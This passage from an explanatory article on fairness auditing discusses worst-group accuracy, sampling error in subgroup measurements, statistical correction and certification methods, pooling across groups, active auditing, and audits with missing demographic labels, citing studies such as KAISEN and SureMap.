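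They tested it on seven data sets, choosing the settings with three levels of knowledge about the groups. With no knowledge, they chose the settings with the best worst-class accuracy. With partial knowledge, they could use one attribute, such as race, but the final score covered further groups, such as combinations of race and gender. With full knowledge, they could use every group in the final score. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the three medical data sets. Where the partial column has two figures, each comes from revealing a different attribute.

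| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Standard training, no knowledge | MARLA, no knowledge | MARLA, partial | MARLA, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 93.3 | 94.2 | 92.6 / 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Intensive care | 72.1 | 78.2 | 78.5 / 79.1 | 79.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 41.7 | 75.3 | 73.4 / 73.3 | 75.2 |

On these data, MARLA did about as well without group knowledge as with it. Some other methods depended on it much more, even though they are meant to train without group labels. With no group knowledge, automatic feature reweighting scored 52.7% on the heart patients' worst group, far below standard training. With partial knowledge it scored 84.0% or 87.6%, depending on the attribute. *ProME* even fits its final layer to validation data with group labels. A reader should check where a method uses group labels before accepting that it works for unknown groups.

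With partial knowledge, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of nine comparisons. It led by 0.8 to 2.4 points in those six, but in three of them the lead was smaller than the standard deviation of its results over three training runs. The evidence that it does better than the strongest alternatives is therefore modest, though its advantage over standard training on the X-rays is large. Even with full knowledge, MARLA can do worse than other methods. On CelebA, it reached 85.0%, while a method that infers the groups from the data reached 89.4%.

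MARLA can fail if the standard model's low-confidence examples are mostly mislabeled, or if the held-out data contain too few people from the group that needs help. The tests are also limited, as any experiment of this kind must be, because the researchers had labels for the groups they hid from the training method and could include those groups in the final score. A hospital has no labels for a truly unknown group, so its worst-group accuracy would leave that group out.

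## How far can a subgroup figure be trusted?

Even when an evaluator has labels for a group, the test may contain too few of its members to measure accuracy well. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a group is 80% and the evaluator tests n members at random. In about 95% of such tests, the observed accuracy will be within

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

of the true one. With 50 cases this margin is 11 percentage points either way, so the evaluator could easily see 70% or 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

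The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men. At 89% accuracy the margin is 4.6 points, and a one-point difference between two training methods amounts to about two men. (Testing both methods on the same pictures removes some of this noise, but not all of it.)

The formula fails for very small groups. If a model gets ten cases out of ten right, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a model with a true accuracy of 75% would also get all ten right about 6% of the time. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but in the police face-matching test each volunteer supplied about ten searches, so 50 searches could come from only five people.

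### The lowest of many figures is too low

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 groups with 50 cases each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on all of them. On average, the lowest observed accuracy will be about 69% and the highest about 90%, a gap of about 21 points that arises by chance.

| Cases in each group | 95% margin for one group | Lowest of 20 groups, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | 69% |
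| 200 | ±5.5 points | 75% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 78% |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points | 79% |

Worst-group accuracy is biased downward because the evaluator picks the group after seeing the results, and so tends to pick one that scored low partly by chance. With 100 groups of 50 examples each, the lowest figure averages about 65%. The bias is smaller when one group is far worse than the rest, since it will nearly always score lowest.

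An evaluator can avoid selecting for bad luck by using half the data to choose the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. In the example, the accuracy measured on the second half would average 80%. But each half has only 25 cases per group, and the chosen group may not be the one where the model is least accurate.

Other summaries of inequality have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six overstated the true differences. When the researchers split 5,000 simulated people evenly into more and more groups, the overstatement grew. A model could therefore look more unequal across languages than across age groups just because there are more languages.

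They propose a correction for one of these measures, the variance of accuracy across groups. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the group figures.

If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 100 groups, and each group has 50 examples, the true variance between groups is zero. But the variance of the observed accuracies averages 0.0032, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance removes this bias.

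Putting a confidence interval around the result is harder. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the figure each time. Each new sample contains the noise of the original test plus noise from the redrawing, so Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much. In their simulation with equal groups, 95% intervals contained the true value 0% of the time with a single correction and 99.7% of the time with the double correction.

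The correction can change an audit's conclusion. On a standard set of US census data, a model's ability to identify high earners seemed to differ by race and by age. After the double correction, the intervals for both differences included zero. The smallest age group was 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

If an evaluator calculates separate 95% intervals for 20 independent groups, at least one will miss the true value in about 64% of audits. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% chance of error equally among the groups. For groups of 50, this widens the margin of error from 11 points to 17. When groups overlap, their errors tend to occur together, so the correction makes the intervals wider than necessary.

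Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for the overlap. In each redrawn sample, they calculate how far every group's figure has moved from its original value, adjust for the group's size, and record the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets the margin for every group. All the groups stay within their margins in at least 95% of samples, so the auditor can look at any group afterwards without losing the guarantee.

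Without the size adjustment, every group would get the same margin, which would have to be wide enough for the smallest group. The adjustment makes the margin shrink with the square root of the group's size, as for an ordinary interval. Below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, a cruder adjustment widens the margin quickly. A group with half that share gets a margin about four times as wide as a group at the threshold.

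Cherian and Candès also have a method for flagging groups. They applied it to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records on 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. The method flags groups whose false positive rate is more than five points above average, and on average at most 10% of its flags should be wrong. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the bounds, but they accept it because a false flag does less harm than wrongly certifying a model as fair.

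Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, avoid redrawing the data. They start by giving each of the n audit cases a weight of 1/n. To test a claim, such as "the model is equally accurate for every group", they change the weights as little as possible until the weighted data fit the claim exactly. The test statistic is

−2 × the sum over cases of ln(n × weight).

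The statistic is zero if the weights need no change and grows as they move apart. If the claim is true and the sample is large, it follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve that gives the auditor the cutoff. In the paper's simulations, this method was several orders of magnitude faster than the bootstrap, and its intervals came closer to their stated coverage.

Both methods assume independent cases from the population of interest and rely on large-sample theory. Tang and colleagues' method also requires a finite list of groups, none with a share close to zero, while Cherian and Candès's method can handle infinitely many. Neither guarantee holds if the cases within a group later change.

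The rule for issuing a certificate matters more than speed. Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the test fails to reject equality. In a group of 50 with a known target of 80% accuracy, a model that gets 34 cases right has a test statistic of 3.99, just above the cutoff of 3.84, so the group fails. With 35 right, it passes. A group with a true accuracy of only 70% would pass 57% of the time, and more often in a smaller audit. Certifying a group only when its confidence bound is good enough avoids this problem, because a smaller sample gives a worse bound.

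### Borrowing information from other groups

Evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into a category called "other". Pooling keeps them separate but moves each group's figure towards the figures for similar groups. Suppose average accuracy is 80%, the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator observes 68% in a group of 50. The sampling variance at 80% is 32 squared points and the variance between groups is 25. The pooled estimate therefore keeps 25 / (25 + 32), or 44%, of the 12-point difference, which gives 74.7%. With 500 cases, the estimate would be 69.4%, because the group's own data would count for more.

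*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses the data to set how much to pool. It treats a group's error as the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each attribute, such as sex or age, and an effect specific to the combination of attributes. The estimate for older women can then draw on data from older men and younger women. The method sets the size of each effect using a formula that estimates the error of the pooled figures without needing the true figures.

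They also pool across organisations that use the same model, which need to share only their group averages and counts. In one test, they trained a model to predict income from Californian census data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories, by race, sex and age. With a tenth of the data, pooling halved the typical error of the group estimates and improved them in all but two places. They didn't score groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, so this test is weaker evidence about the rarest groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates, with confidence intervals, from a related method for groups with fewer than 25 cases.

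SureMap assumes roughly normal errors and the same variance for individual cases in every group. A more serious drawback is that pooling makes groups look more alike. If the true accuracy in the example is 68%, the pooled estimate for that group is almost seven points too high. Pooling lowers the error across groups as a whole, but it may hide the group an auditor most wants to find. Khodak and colleagues warn of overly optimistic conclusions and advise auditors to examine confidence intervals too.

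### Choosing which cases to check

An auditor who can still collect data can sample more cases from the small group. Suppose the auditor can afford to label 1,000 cases and the rare group is 10% of the population. If accuracy is about 80% in both groups, a random sample measures the accuracy gap between them to within 8.3 points. With 500 cases from each group, the margin is 5.0 points, and the auditor can still calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's result by its share of the population.

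Active auditing goes further by choosing each case in the light of earlier answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, apply it to demographic parity, the gap in positive decisions, so the auditor needs the model's decisions but no correct answers. The auditor starts with a set of candidate rules, or bias probes, that predict how decisions differ between members of different groups. The procedure then has three steps:

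1. Draw one person from each group from a pool of unlabelled cases.
2. If the remaining probes disagree about these people, ask the model's owner how the decisions differ. Otherwise, skip them.
3. Discard every probe that predicted the wrong answer, and draw again.

The skipped cases couldn't have eliminated any probes, so asking about them would waste a query. On three data sets, the error after 1,000 queries was generally much smaller than with direct sampling. Reconstructing the whole model sometimes had almost no error, but it reveals more of the model to the auditor.

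The savings depend on the candidates including the right probe and the pool representing the population. The basic version also requires the owner to answer honestly. A second version queries several similar cases and takes the most common answer, which works if the owner falsifies fewer than half the answers and similar cases usually get similar decisions. On COMPAS, with a 40% chance of falsification, the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

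Accuracy is harder to audit this way because the owner's answers don't include the true outcomes. Unlabelled cases can still help. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that predicts the missing outcomes, calibrates the predictions, and combines them with a smaller labelled sample.

### No gap, or too few cases to see one

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of members of a group a model must reject before an auditor can conclude that it disadvantages them. If the model rejects half the population, it must reject at least nine in a group of ten. If it rejects 90% of the population, the group must have at least 35 members for even the rejection of every member to be enough. All 35 would be rejected by chance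 2.5% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 35 times).

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines an audit's resolution limit as the point where the statistical uncertainty is larger than the gap being measured. The paper proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If a gap's interval runs from 4 to 26 points, it counts as 4, and if the interval includes zero, it counts as zero. This stops developers from training a model to remove gaps that are only noise. Publishing the score is risky because the final score averages over all groups, so a developer could lower it by dividing the population into groups so small that nearly all their gaps count as zero.

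### KAISEN: when an audit misses a known gap

Real data can't show how often an audit is wrong, since nobody knows the true gaps. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) therefore generated synthetic patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, with 15 attributes such as race, insurance and housing. In some versions they distorted features linked to disadvantage, so that the model relied on misleading clues. In others they gave uninsured patients many wrong labels.

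They measured the largest difference between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. For each attribute, they also estimated the smallest gap that an audit would detect 80% of the time:

detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n),

where n is the number of sick patients in the smallest group and 0.3 is an assumed rate.

| Attribute | Average gap (points) | Sick patients in smallest group | Detectable gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
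|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 70 | 3 | 102 | not tested |
| Insurance | 51 | 39 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The audit had little chance of detecting an 11-point age gap, so the lack of a significant result for age is no evidence that the model treats age groups equally. A report that listed only significant results would show no problem for either age or sex. Roy and colleagues therefore report the number of sick patients in the smallest group and the detectable gap beside each result. For race and insurance combined, the detectable gap exceeds 100 points, which is the largest gap possible. The 70-point figure is also a maximum over 14 groups, some of them tiny, so chance probably inflates it.

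By this standard, the audit had too few patients for 12 of the 15 attributes. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that both groups in a comparison are as small as the smallest group, and several of the 12 attributes had significant gaps for all 16 diseases.

An audit can also miss a problem if it tests the wrong features. Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic that changes suspect features and checks whether the predictions move. It identified the cause in all 144 cases when given the right features, but missed the model's fault in all 48 cases when given unrelated ones. In 36 of those 48 it found no material disparity, and in the other 12 it wrongly identified the labels as the cause. Nothing in the output distinguished these results from correct ones.

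Monitoring over time had a similar weakness. An alarm that tracked the gap between insurance groups detected 40 of 48 deliberate changes, taking about 3,000 patients on average, and gave 27 false alarms. Roy and colleagues generated three sets of patients using different random seeds. All the false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm threshold that works for one hospital's patients may therefore fail at another hospital.

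### Missing demographic labels

Many organisations don't know the race or sex of everyone they assess. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested whether missing data of this kind changes which method an audit recommends. Tomar used US census data for four prediction tasks, including income and employment. Each task had 28 splits into training and test data, by year or by state, and Tomar ran each split with five random seeds.

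In each audit, Tomar used one of four selection rules to choose between standard training and four ways to reduce unfairness. Tomar then hid some of the race and sex labels, either at random or mostly outside the largest group, and checked whether the choice changed.

| Comparison | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| All labels present, different random seed | 53.8% |
| 80% of labels kept, at random | 20.1% |
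| 10% kept, at random | 42.2% |
| 10% target, labels mostly lost outside the largest group | 44.6% |
| No labels kept | 60.2% |
| No labels kept, identical methods merged | 43.7% |

Across all the settings with hidden labels, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning a complete audit with another seed changed it even more often, so the 37.3% figure alone doesn't show that missing labels make audits unreliable.

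Most of the 60.2% figure comes from treating identical methods as different because they have different names. Two of the methods need labels, and without them they make exactly the same predictions as standard training. An alphabetical rule then breaks the tie, so the audit seems to recommend a different method. When Tomar counts the identical methods as one, the figure falls below the rate for a change of seed.

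The comparison isn't quite equal, because a new seed also changes which census records the audit samples and hiding labels doesn't. The 53.8% therefore reflects changes in the records as well as randomness in the algorithms. Tomar also kept all the labels for measuring the groups and choosing the method. A real auditor would be missing labels there too, which would make the group figures less reliable, so the study probably understates the damage from missing labels.

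The worst-off combination of race and sex changed in 58.4% of comparisons between standard models that differed only in their random seed. Tomar advises auditors to publish how often this happens and how often a simple rerun changes the recommendation.

New York City already requires some of the other disclosures on Tomar's list. Audits of automated hiring tools there must include the number of people whose demographic category is unknown. The city's rules also let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 5,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 99 people, which is large enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about eight points.
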